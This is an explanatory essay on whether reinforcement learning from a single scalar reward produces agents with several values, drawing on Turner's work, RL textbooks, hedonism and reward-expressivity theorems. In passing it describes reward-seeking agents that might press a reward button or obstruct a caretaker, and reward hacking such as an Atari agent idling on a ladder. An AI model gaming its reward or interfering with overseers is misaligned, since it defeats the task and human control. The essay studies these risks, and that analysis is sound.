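# Whether training on a single scalar signal produces agents with plural values

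## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a computer program, using a single number called the reward. The agent acts, its trainer or its surroundings send back a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the agent to make behaviour that earned high rewards more common. Suppose someone trains a tidying robot by pressing a button that gives it +1 each time it drops a piece of rubbish into a bin. At all other times it receives 0. After enough practice the robot keeps the building spotless. Suppose it has also become clever enough that one can sensibly ask what it wants.

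Perhaps the robot wants the +1 rewards and puts up with rubbish to get them. Perhaps it wants clean rooms, or full bins. Or it may want several things, caring most about clear floors in the corridors and full bins in the kitchen. Watching it do its usual work won't settle the matter, because every successful trip to the bin cleans the room, fills the bin and sets off the button. These possibilities lead to different behaviour only in unusual circumstances. If the trainer leaves the button on a desk, a robot that wants reward has a reason to press it, but one that wants clean rooms doesn't. When the caretaker comes to empty the bins, a robot that wants them full has a reason to get in the way.

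In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner used a similar robot to argue that reward shapes an agent's motivations without becoming its goal. If he is right, training on a single scalar reward could produce an agent with plural values, meaning several ends that it pursues for their own sake. Whether it does depends on how the agent learns, which requires some terms to explain.

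### Reward, return, policy and value function

The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), describes a robot that collects empty drink cans. It gets +1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery dies and a person has to rescue it. Collecting cans and avoiding rescues are different concerns, but the reward puts them on one scale, where one rescue cancels out three cans. The signal is a *scalar*, a single number that doesn't record what it was given for.

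The robot's *return* is the total reward it collects from now on, usually with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at time t, and γ, the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a can collected on the fifth step from now counts for 0.9⁴, or about 0.66 of a can. A robot with a high return will sometimes recharge, even though recharging earns no immediate reward.

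A *policy* is the part of the agent that maps situations to actions. For each state s, it gives the probability of taking each action a, written π(a|s). The can robot's policy might be to recharge nine times in ten when the battery is low. In most current systems the policy is a neural network. Training changes the network's weights, often billions of numbers, which determine these probabilities.

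A *value function* estimates the return an agent can expect if it starts in a given state and keeps following a given policy. For the can robot, a canteen at the end of lunch has a high value even before the robot picks anything up, because it usually goes on to collect cans there. This forecast of reward is different from a value in the sense that matters for the tidying robot, which is something the robot pursues for its own sake. An agent could have either one without the other.

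In *Introduction*, the first chapter of their book, Sutton and Barto show how a learner can build such forecasts in tic-tac-toe. The player keeps a table with one number for each board position, its current estimate of the chance of winning from there. Won positions start at 1, lost and drawn ones at 0, and all others at 0.5. After each move, except for occasional random exploratory ones, the player shifts the number for the earlier position a fraction of the way towards the number for the later one. Over many games, credit for a win spreads back to the early moves that set it up. *Credit assignment* is the problem of deciding which earlier actions or computations a reward should strengthen or weaken, and much of the disagreement about values is about what credit assignment does.

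Agents also differ in whether they have a model of their environment, which predicts the state and reward that will follow an action. Before it sets off down a long corridor on a low battery, a *model-based* robot can predict how the trip would probably end. A *model-free* robot can't make that prediction, and turns towards the charger because doing so in similar states has worked out well before. A model-based agent may choose between plans by comparing the reward it predicts for each, in which case reward enters its decisions directly. Reward affects a model-free agent during training but needn't appear anywhere in its decisions. In September 2023 Turner added a note restricting his essay to model-free policy gradient methods, such as the widely used PPO and REINFORCE, which adjust the policy directly. In the body of the essay, he still expects the main lessons to carry over to model-based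 agents.

### Where a language model's reward comes from

Language models go through a longer process, which starts without any reward. In pretraining, as Lambert (2025) describes it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the network learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. The resulting model can continue a document but doesn't reliably answer a user. For example, Lambert prompts Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model that has only been pretrained, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It outputs George W. Bush, then continues with text about Jeb Bush, internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders.

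Next the trainers continue next-token prediction on a curated set of questions and good answers, which teaches the format. Reward comes in only after this step. People compare pairs of answers, and the trainers fit a second network, the reward model, to those comparisons so it can give any answer a single score. The language model writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the update makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the 2022 model that established this recipe, using comparisons on about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and about 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning. In a newer variant, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program scores each answer by checking it, for example by testing whether a maths solution is correct.

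One score usually covers a whole answer of hundreds of tokens. A robot that learns from scratch begins by acting more or less at random, whereas a language model has already been trained on a great deal of human writing before its first reward, including writing about what people want and about rewards. Trainers commonly add a penalty for drifting too far from the pretrained model. The reward stage can also use much less compute than pretraining. For the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, Lambert gives 147,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning against 2.8 million for pretraining the underlying model, about 5%.

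If a language model has several values after reinforcement learning, they may have come from its pretraining text rather than from the reward, so they would be weak evidence that a scalar signal can create plural values. Turner wrote in 2022 that he hadn't yet tried to analyse what pretraining changes. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning takes a growing share of the compute behind leading models, which makes the 5% figure a poor guide to newer ones.

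### Selecting among agents and adjusting one agent

A trainer can use a score in two quite different ways. One is to build a hundred tidying robots with slightly different fixed policies, add up the +1s each earns in a week, keep the ten best, and fill the building with randomly altered copies of those. No robot learns anything this way. The other is to keep one robot and change its policy a little after each batch of rewards. People who say that training "selects for" agents with high reward are often describing the second procedure as if it were the first.

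Selection and step-by-step adjustment use very different amounts of information. Sutton and Barto point out that when an evolutionary method scores a tic-tac-toe policy by its wins, it credits all of the policy's behaviour, even moves that never came up in a game. A method that learns during play can credit particular positions. Under selection, a robot's pointless fondness for polishing door handles could persist for generations in a lineage that is good with rubbish, since only the week's total counts. Under step-by-step adjustment, it matters what the robot was doing, and where, when the reward arrived. An argument that reward leaves behind values tied to particular situations relies on this information about actions and places.

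The split isn't perfectly clean, and language models now provide examples on both sides of it. In evolution strategies, as described in *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026), the trainer makes many copies of a model, adds small random noise to each copy's weights, scores every copy, and uses the scores to combine the perturbations into one update of the original. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to all the weights of language models with billions of parameters. It reports that the method beat established reinforcement learning implementations in several ways, including less specification gaming (scoring well by an unintended route, which the paper calls reward hacking). Evolution strategies generate variation first and then select by reward, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) likens the difference between this and ordinary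 reinforcement learning to the difference between natural selection and conditioning an animal.

There is also a mathematical reason for caution about contrasting selection with gradient descent. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) proves that, in the limit of small mutations, training a network by randomly mutating its weights and selecting on the results is equivalent to gradient descent (adjusting every weight in the direction that reduces the error) with random noise, which averages out over many runs. The paper's simulations showed the correspondence for mutations of finite size as well, in shallow and deep networks. Blind selection and calculated adjustment can therefore follow the same path on average, so anyone who bases a conclusion on the difference between them has to explain why it matters in the case at hand.

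It plausibly does matter for biological evolution. The theorem covers mutations that act directly on the weights of the network doing the task, but evolution alters genomes, which build brains that go on learning for decades.

### The argument in four premises

The case for plural values runs as follows.

1. Reward strengthens whatever produced the rewarded act.
2. The strengthening is specific to the situation. It makes the act more likely in similar circumstances and has less effect elsewhere.
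3. An agent that earns reward in many different situations therefore ends up with many different values, each strongest where it formed.
4. Evolution shows that selection on one measure can yield many motives. It selected for inclusive fitness (reproductive success counted in copies of genes, through offspring and through help to relatives), and it produced people who care about much else.

Turner illustrates the opening steps with an evening out. You eat pizza with friends, the taste triggers reward in your brain, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as that the pizza shop is nearby or that it will be fun to see your friends. Those thoughts then come more readily on similar evenings. Unless you were thinking about your reward circuitry at the time, this doesn't strengthen a desire for reward.

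He has since weakened the first premise, which originally described reward as reinforcing the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he withdrew that as a general claim about policy gradient methods, and the essay now claims that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. The revised claim is easier to defend, but it is about behaviour, so the argument depends more on the third premise. A robot that reliably grabs a can on sight may have only a habit. To count as valuing clear floors, it would have to find new ways to keep them clear when the habit fails, and the first two premises don't guarantee that it would.

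The fourth premise, unlike the others, is a precedent. Turner uses it mainly to argue that selecting for reward needn't produce agents that pursue reward above all, since selecting for fitness didn't produce people who pursue fitness above all. The premise could hold even if the proposed mechanism were wrong.

The conclusion also has two parts, and one can be false while the other is true. A robot that wanted only clean rooms would show that reward need not become the goal, but it would have only one value. A robot that wanted clean rooms and also, a little, the +1s would have plural values, including reward. Turner thinks intelligent agents will probably value reward in this weak, secondary way.

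### The rival expectation

Many people expect an agent trained on reward to come to want reward. Turner calls such an agent a *reward optimizer*, and his test is whether it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. Which kind of agent training produces matters because the trainer of a reward optimizer must worry about who controls the reward button, while the trainer of an agent with many values must worry about which situations formed them.

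Respected teaching texts support the expectation. Sutton and Barto open by defining reinforcement learning as learning what to do to "maximize a numerical reward signal", and later write that "the agent always learns to maximize its reward". OpenAI's *Part 1*, a lesson in its online course on reinforcement learning, also describes the agent's goal as maximizing its cumulative reward. Turner says he still believed this after completing a doctorate on reinforcement learning theory.

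These sentences can be read as stating a problem, in which case they can't be used to predict what a trained network will care about. Sutton and Barto warn that "reinforcement learning" names both a problem and the methods for solving it, and that mixing up the two causes many confusions. The LessWrong essay *Two notions of a goal* makes a related distinction between a success metric and a target state. The number of +1s can be the metric by which a training procedure improves the robot, while the state the robot steers towards is a clean room. After training stops, the robot still steers towards a clean room, but the +1s are no longer used to improve it.

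Sutton and Barto recommend rewarding a chess program only for winning, because a program rewarded for taking pieces might find ways to take pieces and lose. The textbook view leaves open whether such a program wants reward and has learned that taking pieces produces it, or has come to want the pieces themselves.

Turner himself raises a better reason to expect reward-seeking, one that doesn't depend on definitions. If an agent trains on a broad range of tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, a habit of thinking about mazes helps only with the mazes, while a habit of thinking about reward could help with every task and so be strengthened on all of them. He replies that such training favours doing the tasks just as strongly, and that wanting reward is only one motive that would lead an agent to do them. That is true, but it leaves open which motive training is most likely to produce.

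## What it means for an agent to have several values

The tidying robot pursues rubbish, bins, its charger and open doors. It may want all of these only because they lead to clean rooms, in which case it has one value and several means to it. Garson (2016), in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, sets out the usual distinction. A desire is *instrumental* if the agent has it only because the agent believes that satisfying it will promote some other desire, and *ultimate* otherwise. An agent can have several ultimate desires, these can conflict, and a desire can change from instrumental to ultimate or back. An agent has plural values if it has at least two ultimate desires.

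The robot might want full bins partly because they go with clean floors and partly for their own sake. Full bins would still be one of its values, because it would still want them to some degree if it learned that they did nothing for the floors. So the basic test is to change what the robot believes about how full bins affect the floors. Suppose the caretaker fits every room with a chute that takes rubbish straight to the basement, and the robot understands what the chute does. If it wanted full bins only as a way to get clean rooms, it should start using the chute at once. If it carries rubbish past the chute to fill a bin, either it cares about something besides clean rooms or it is acting out of habit.

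Moving the bin helps to show whether a robot is pursuing full bins as an end or only following a habit. A robot that wants full bins will look for the bin in the next room, while one that has only learned a route will drive to where the bin used to be.

Varied behaviour is weak evidence of plural values, because an agent with a single goal may do many different things to reach it. *Reward is enough* (Silver and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. To get more pebbles, the agent might learn about tides, persuade people to help, quarry stone and build a corporation. If it values only pebbles, it would abandon the corporation once it found a faster way to get them.

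Trade-offs are better evidence. Suppose the robot gives up some clean rooms for full bins, and vice versa, when neither helps the other. Then neither is merely a means to the other. Both could still be means to some third thing, and for humans there is an obvious candidate.

### Pleasure as the only end

According to *psychological hedonism*, people want food, friends and music only for the pleasure these bring or the pain they prevent. Almost everyone agrees that people want pleasure, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* points out that the distinctive claim is that nothing else matters. Hedonism is the hardest view for a believer in plural values to answer, because most of what people pursue also brings them pleasure. A hedonist would say that on Turner's pizza evening you wanted the enjoyment, and that the pizza and the friends were ways to get it.

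To decide between the two accounts, we need choices where you can get the thing without the pleasure or the pleasure without the thing. Suppose a friend is in hospital and you expect a dull, upsetting visit. If you want only pleasure, you'll stay at home, unless the guilt of not going would be worse than the visit. Or suppose a drug could give you all the enjoyment of the pizza evening while you sat alone on the sofa. If you want only the enjoyment, you have no reason to prefer the restaurant.

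The philosopher Robert Nozick's *experience machine* (1974) is a more extreme version. It would give you whatever experiences you liked, and while inside you couldn't tell them from real life. Hedonists have to predict that people who trusted the machine would connect themselves to it. Like many philosophers, Singh uses the case in *Is Pleasure all that Matters* to argue that pleasure isn't our only motive.

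A pill is a clearer example because it involves no illusion. It would remove your desire to see your friends and leave you slightly happier alone than you are now with them. You should take it if you want friends only for the pleasure, but you have a reason to refuse if you want them for their own sake, even though you expect to be content afterwards.

A hedonist can answer that people refuse because the thought of the machine or the pill upsets them. That may be true, but they are still turning down the option they expect to bring more pleasure. Garson distinguishes two kinds of hedonism. On the ordinary doctrine, which he calls *inferential hedonism*, people want other things only because they believe those things will bring them pleasure. On *reinforcement hedonism*, which he defends, people can want anything for its own sake, including someone else's welfare, but an ultimate desire lasts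 only if they feel pleasure when they satisfy it or imagine satisfying it. For example, a monk's desire for sex can last all his life, even if he never has it, because he enjoys the thought of it.

Reinforcement hedonism has the same structure as Turner's claim about reward, with pleasure in place of reward. It also makes the tests harder to interpret. Suppose you stopped enjoying pizza and your desire for it faded over several months. That wouldn't show that you had wanted pizza only for the enjoyment, since an ultimate desire that depended on reinforcement would fade too. The speed of the change is more informative, because an instrumental desire should disappear as soon as you stop believing you will enjoy pizza, before you eat another slice.

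The evidence about people leans against inferential hedonism but doesn't settle the matter. Garson reports that some patients who take the drug L-DOPA for Parkinson's disease compulsively want more of it even though they don't enjoy it much, and may know this. He also accepts Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson's argument that evolution would more probably have given parents an ultimate concern for their children. But he thinks a decisive refutation would need a well-documented case of a person who strongly wants something while expecting no pleasure from it at all, and he finds none.

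Some defences of psychological hedonism make it untestable. People usually feel some satisfaction when they get what they wanted, whether or not the thing itself is pleasant, and a Gifford lecturer thinks this pleasure has played a large role in the doctrine's history. If a hedonist counts it as the pleasure they were seeking, every successful action confirms the theory. But people feel this satisfaction because they already wanted the thing, so it doesn't explain why they wanted it. Heathwood (2006), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, takes psychological hedonism, on its natural reading, to be an empirical claim about psychology, so people's choices could refute it.

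Hedonism has a single end only if pleasure is a single thing, which philosophers dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* describes critics who doubt that the pleasures of poetry, music and a fireside chat share a common feeling. Defenders reply that the activities and sensations differ but their pleasantness is the same. If the critics are right, a person who pursues all of these pleasures has several ends.

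What an agent values is a separate question from what is good. Ethical hedonists think that only pleasure has worth, while pluralists add such things as knowledge, justice and beauty. The entry on pleasure in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people have used the word "hedonism" for claims about motives and for claims about worth, but the two are independent. An ethical hedonist can accept that people want fame for its own sake and think them foolish. A robot that wanted both clean rooms and full bins for their own sake would have plural values even if full bins were worthless. The two debates are easy to confuse because both use the experience machine. The judgement that life in the machine would be worse is evidence about what is good, and only a readiness to refuse the machine is evidence about motives.

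### Many ends on one scale

A robot with two ultimate ends will sometimes have to choose between them, and it can do so consistently. Suppose it ranks situations by the formula 3C + 2B, where C is the number of clean rooms and B is the number of full bins. It would give up two clean rooms for four full bins, but not for two full bins. Economists call such a formula a *utility function*. This one produces a single number and has two terms, each for something the robot wants for its own sake. A more complex formula could give full bins extra weight in the kitchen and clean floors extra weight in the corridors.

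The robot's formula summarises its preferences. It doesn't show that the robot really wants a high score, with clean rooms and full bins as means to it. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences among gambles meet four conditions, some utility function exists whose expected value ranks the gambles in the same order. The function's scale is arbitrary, so the formula 6C + 4B + 100 describes exactly the same robot. When people say that an agent maximises one number, they may mean a quantity in the world that the agent tries to get, such as pebbles or button presses, or only a way to write down how the agent ranks many things.

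For some agents with several ends, no such formula exists. For example, a robot might put people's safety absolutely first and use cleanliness only to break ties. It prefers a clean room with nobody hurt to a dirty room with nobody hurt, and it prefers either to a clean room with somebody hurt. If it is offered a gamble between the best and worst of these outcomes, it prefers the dirty room for certain whenever there is any chance of injury, and prefers the gamble when there is none. It is never indifferent between the two, but a utility function would require some probability at which it was. Some theorists argue that capable agents will come under pressure to adopt consistent trade-offs, but an agent that did so could still have many ends.

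### What a step-by-step reward can express

Reward is more restricted than a utility because a trainer gives it step by step, while the agent acts. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a scalar signal that the agent receives. If so, the restriction does not rule out any goals.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, examined the hypothesis by imagining a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and writes a reward function for a learner, Bob. The reward is *Markov*, meaning it depends only on the current step and not on the history before it. Alice can state her task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. For each format, they proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express. One such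 task is to keep moving in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is.

For example, suppose a cleaning robot alternates between a kitchen and a hall, and can mop or sweep in each. Alice wants it to mop exactly one of the rooms and doesn't mind which. She sets a reward for each job so that mopping the kitchen and sweeping the hall earns 10 per round, and so does sweeping the kitchen and mopping the hall. A robot that mops both rooms and a robot that sweeps both do, between them, the same four jobs as the two robots that do what Alice wants, so their rewards must also add up to 20. At least one of these two unwanted robots therefore earns 10 or more, and Alice's reward hasn't ruled it out.

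Such failures are common, at least in small worlds. Abel and colleagues tested many settings, most with four states and three actions. For each setting they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, and in nearly all settings some of the sets had no matching reward. They also gave efficient algorithms that find a matching reward whenever one exists.

Alice could solve her problem by using two rewards, one for mopping and one for sweeping, and requiring each to total at least one job per round. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves more generally that for any set of deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, there is a reward with several dimensions that captures the set. She could also keep a single reward and add a memory of the last room to the robot's state, so that she can reward the robot for switching tools.

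In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly when the reward hypothesis is true. They considered preferences over histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. They proved that a Markov reward can express such preferences if and only if those preferences meet five conditions, von Neumann and Morgenstern's four plus a new one about time.

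| Condition | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent | Treating justice and mercy as impossible to compare |
| Transitivity | No cycles of preference | Preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea |
| Independence | Mixing the same third prospect into both options, at the same odds, never changes which is better | Maximising a taxi's fares within an average battery budget |
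| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and the worst prospect is exactly as good as the middle one | Accepting no risk of injury for any gain |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same first step to two futures multiplies the gap between them by a factor from 0 to 1 and never reverses it | Mopping exactly one of two rooms |

When all five conditions hold, the utility of a history obeys the equation

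u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where t is the first step and h is everything after it. The reward for the step and the discounted utility of the rest add up to the utility of the whole. Unlike the fixed discount rate in the textbook return, the discount here can vary from step to step. If only the time condition fails, a utility function still exists, but the reward for a step may have to depend on everything that went before.

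The taxi in the table shows how an ordinary goal can break independence. Suppose it must stay within its battery budget on average. Plan A earns £10 and uses exactly the budget, while plan B earns £50 but uses one unit too many, so the taxi prefers A. Now suppose a coin toss decides each day whether the taxi follows its plan or stays parked, earning nothing and using one unit less than the budget. Plan B then meets the budget on average and earns an average of £25 a day, against £5 for plan A, so the taxi prefers B.

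An agent can have several ends without violating any of the conditions. A self-driving taxi that trades safety, punctuality and energy against each other at fixed rates at each step can learn from a single reward. Some ways of combining ends do violate the conditions, such as setting a limit on an average or giving one end absolute priority over another.

These theorems concern what Alice can ask for. Abel and colleagues set aside how reward affects the learning process. Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to a designer's goals, but they don't show that an agent will adopt them. Bob could learn from a reward that perfectly expresses Alice's task and still end up wanting something else.

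In *Reward is enough*, Silver and colleagues propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. They say that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and that a solution to the general problem of maximising reward will also cover special cases. Vamplew and colleagues reply that the scalar is the special case, because a single reward is a list of rewards with one entry. They add that weighted sums miss some good compromises. Suppose three taxi policies score 10 for speed and 0 for comfort, 0 for speed and 10 for comfort, and 4 for both. For any weights that add up to 1, one of the extreme policies scores at least 5, while the balanced policy scores 4. Multiplying the two scores would favour the balanced policy, but a trainer can't in general break a product of totals into rewards for separate steps.

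They also argue that an agent with separate rewards can learn about each one and adjust quickly when priorities change, and that animals have many drives, including hunger, thirst and the need for company. But they concede that an agent that receives only one scalar might construct internal rewards of its own. Their example is evolution, which gave animals many such rewards. They object on practical grounds that the agent would have to modify its own internal structure, and that designers would do better to specify several rewards directly. That may persuade engineers, but it doesn't rule out plural values arising from a scalar.

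### Blended and single-standard rewards

A scalar signal can track one thing or combine several standards. The tidying robot's button tracks rubbish in bins, and a program that checks maths answers tracks correctness. A reward model fitted to many people's comparisons combines several standards, since some raters may care most about accuracy and others about politeness or brevity.

*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) explicitly combines two scores into one reward for agents that search for information before answering a question. The reward is a score from 0 to 1 for the answer, plus 0.25 times a score from 0 to 1 for progress in finding the relevant information. A perfect answer therefore always scores higher than a completely wrong one, whatever the quality of the search. When several attempts have equally good answers, the search score separates them, so the agent can learn to search better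 even from a batch in which every attempt fails. The same total can come from different combinations. For example, 0.6 could mean an answer score of 0.6 with no search progress, or an answer score of 0.4 with a search score of 0.8. Training on many attempts will still favour both good answers and good searches.

If an agent trained on a reward that blends two standards came to care about both for their own sake, the natural explanation would be that its trainers had put both into the reward. Its values would copy those standards, perhaps with some distortion. The argument that reward leaves behind many values implies, more surprisingly, that even a reward that tracks only one thing can produce them. For example, a robot that earns +1 only for putting rubbish in bins might come to care about quiet corridors as well. Finding several values in a chatbot trained on many raters' judgements would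 be weak evidence for this, even if one could rule out pretraining as their source. A blended reward can also leave an agent with a single value, such as the raters' approval.

Sometimes a reward unintentionally blends what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes an AI assistant that learns what a woman likes from her choices. She picks vegetables over ice cream, either because she likes them better or because she prefers ice cream but eats vegetables for her health. In the first case the assistant should cook more vegetables, and in the second it should look for healthier ice cream.

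The common method of learning rewards from human comparisons can't distinguish these cases. It assumes people pick whichever of two short stretches of behaviour contains more reward. But people also consider where each stretch leads, so the learned reward partly reflects their forecast of what will follow. Marklund and colleagues proved that if people choose this way, unlimited comparisons of single steps produce a learned reward that expresses the same preferences as the value function, the forecast of future reward. The method then treats promising situations as if they were good in themselves.

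This can do serious damage, as adding numbers to their simplest example shows. An agent starts in a waiting state, which takes about 100 steps on average to leave. It then passes through a halfway state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal with a reward of 20, and returns to the start. A full round earns 19 over about 102 steps, or 0.19 per step. If the learned reward wrongly assigns +1 to the halfway state because people recognise it as progress, a full round appears to earn about 0.2 per step, while staying in the halfway state appears to earn 1 per step. An agent that maximises the learned reward will stay there forever, and its true reward will be −1 per step, the worst possible average.

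Something similar happened in 2018, when Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to get a key and complete the level. The learned reward was high when the agent moved up the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. The training had a single purpose, to complete the level, but the agent also received reward for progress towards it, so the learned reward combined more than one standard.

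## How a reward signal changes an agent without becoming its goal

The agent on the ladder in *Montezuma's Revenge* gave up the game and collected more reward. It may have wanted reward, but an agent that liked ladders or had a fixed habit of moving up would have done the same. Knowing exactly what a reward does to an agent helps us judge which motives training is likely to produce. For the simplest learning methods, one short formula describes this effect.

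With these methods, the policy usually does not observe the reward. The tidying robot's network takes in camera images and outputs a probability for each action. The +1 goes to a separate program, the training algorithm, which uses it to change the network's weights.

### One update, step by step

REINFORCE, one of the policy gradient methods that Turner's essay is about, changes the policy after an action by

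Δθ = α · G · ∇θ log π(a|s)

Here θ is the policy's parameters, the adjustable numbers such as a network's weights, and Δθ is the change in them. The step size α is a positive number, normally small, that the trainer picks. G is the return that followed the action. The gradient has one entry for each parameter, which is the rate at which the logarithm of π(a|s), the probability of the action the robot took in situation s, changes as that parameter increases. Moving the parameters along the gradient makes that action more likely there, and moving them the opposite way makes it less likely.

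The return multiplies every entry of the gradient by the same number. This scales the change to the policy, and a negative return reverses it, but the direction otherwise depends only on where the robot was and what it did there. A +1 for binning a can in the kitchen and a +1 for recharging in the corridor change the policy differently because they multiply different gradients.

For example, suppose the robot works in a kitchen and a corridor, and whenever it sees rubbish it either picks it up or drives on. For each room the policy stores two numbers, a preference p for picking up and a preference d for driving on. It turns them into a probability like this:

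π(pick up | kitchen) = eᵖ / (eᵖ + eᵈ)

All four numbers start at 0, so each action has a 50% chance in each room. In the gradient for this policy, the entry for the action the robot took is 1 minus that action's probability. The entry for the other action in the same room is the negative of its probability. The entries for the other room are 0.

The robot picks up a can in the kitchen and earns +1. With a step size of 1, which is far larger than trainers normally use but makes the effect easy to see, the kitchen's p rises by 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 and its d falls by 0.5. The chance that the robot picks up the next piece of rubbish in the kitchen rises from 50% to about 73%, while in the corridor it stays at 50%. A reward of 2 would have raised the kitchen's chance to 88%, a reward of −1 would have lowered it to 27%, and a reward of 0 would have left it unchanged.

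Real networks process images from every room with the same weights, so an update in the kitchen also changes what the robot does elsewhere. How much its behavior there changes depends on how the policy stores its preferences, as four versions of the same example show.

| How the policy stores its preferences | Kitchen after one reward there | Corridor after the same reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A separate pair of numbers for each room | 73% | 50% |
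| One pair for both rooms | 73% | 73% |
| One general pair, plus an extra pair for each room | 88% | 73% |
| One pair, multiplied by +1 in bright rooms and −1 in dark ones | 73% | 27% |

In the last version the kitchen is bright and the corridor is dark, so a reward for picking up a can in the kitchen makes the robot less likely to pick one up in the corridor. Nobody would design a robot this way on purpose, but a network with billions of weights can contain connections its trainers never planned. Turner gives a related example. If you already run away from wolves and a bear frightens you, you can easily learn to run away from large furry animals in general, because you already have most of the concept. So whether reward leaves behind values tied to particular situations depends on the network as well as the reward. If the robot had one pair of numbers for both rooms, everything it learned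 in the kitchen would also affect what it did in the corridor.

When a return follows a long series of actions, REINFORCE applies the formula to each of them. If the robot happened to spin before it picked up the can, spinning becomes more likely too. Spinning doesn't affect the reward, so these accidental changes tend to cancel out over many attempts.

The average update over many attempts also connects the formula to maximising reward. Suppose that picking up earns 1 and driving on earns 0. At the start, the robot picks up half the time, which adds 0.5 to p, and drives on half the time, which adds nothing. The average change is 0.25, which is the rate at which the robot's expected reward grows as p increases. In general, the average REINFORCE update points in the direction in which expected return rises fastest. If picking up and driving on both earned 1, the average change would be zero,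 because half of the updates would raise p by 0.5 and half would lower it by 0.5.

Stanford (2026) course slides on reinforcement learning describe the REINFORCE gradient as the imitation gradient "weighted by reward". When a robot learns by imitation, the trainer records a person tidying up and raises the probability that the robot will do what the person did. REINFORCE makes the same adjustment for the robot's own actions, multiplied by the return. A robot trained by imitation needn't want to imitate anyone, and a robot trained with REINFORCE likewise needn't want reward, although it might.

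### Why a reward is not a utility

Turner concludes from this picture that trained agents won't primarily value reward. He also concludes that a reward function is a schedule for reinforcing behaviour, though he thinks most practitioners treat it as a statement of how good different outcomes are.

The kitchen example supports his point. A utility function that assigns 1 to picking up and 0 to driving on describes the same preferences as one that assigns 11 and 10, but using these numbers as rewards can train very different robots. If the robot first drives on, a reward of 0 leaves its preferences unchanged, while a reward of 10 with a step size of 1 raises its preference for driving on by 5 and lowers its preference for picking up by 5. The chance that it picks up the next piece of rubbish then drops to about 0.005%, and it may drive past more than 20,000 pieces before it tries picking one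 up and finds that doing so earns an extra point.

Trainers have ways to avoid this extreme case. With small steps, the average update depends only on the difference between the two rewards, which is 1 either way. Many methods also subtract a forecast of the return from G before applying the formula, which removes most of the constant. Even so, a reward's effect depends on the step size, what the robot happens to try, and how likely it already was to try it, none of which matters for a utility function.

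Turner also points to reward shaping, in which trainers give small rewards for progress, such as turning towards the bin. They reward turning because the reward helps the robot learn, not because they think turning is valuable in itself.

But he goes too far when he says reward doesn't express relative goodness at all. The average update favours whatever earns more reward, so a trainer who rewards clean rooms more than dirty ones is in effect marking clean rooms as better. The theorems about Alice and Bob concern this use of reward and remain useful.

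### From the pizza to the button

*Reward is not the optimization target* presents Turner's case about motives by comparing two evenings when you eat pizza. On an ordinary evening, reward strengthens thoughts about friends and the nearby shop. On the other, you think, "in this situation, eating pizza sure will activate my reward circuitry," and credit assignment strengthens that thought as well. If this happened often, you would increasingly act in order to get reward, though not purely for that reason, because you would still have been thinking about the shop and the slice. Turner regards this as the most direct way for an agent to become a reward optimizer, and it starts with an agent that already makes some decisions for the sake of reward.

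He then suggests replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater", since "reward" sounds like something anybody would want. A trainer presses the cognition-updater button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. At that moment the robot's network is processing images of rubbish and bins, so the update changes how it responds to them. This process doesn't require the robot to know that the button exists.

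So far this agrees with the formula, where the return is only a multiplier and the update doesn't add a representation of reward to the network. But the formula doesn't rule out such a representation, and the example of the pizza evenings is less reliable than it seems, for two reasons.

In November 2022, Turner withdrew the claim that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. Suppose the robot's preferences give it only a 10% chance of picking up a can, and it happens to pick one up anyway. The computation in its network favoured driving on. With a reward of 1 and a step size of 1, the update raises the chance of picking up to about 40% by weakening that computation. A robot that was already 99% likely to pick up the can would hardly change. Some sentences in the essay still describe reward as reinforcing the computations that lead to it, and the pizza story encourages the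 same reading.

The correction matters because the pizza argument seems to reason that if there were no thoughts about reward, there were none to strengthen. That isn't enough if an update can build new computations. Neural networks begin as random numbers and still learn to recognise faces and follow the meaning of a sentence, because these abilities help with the training task.

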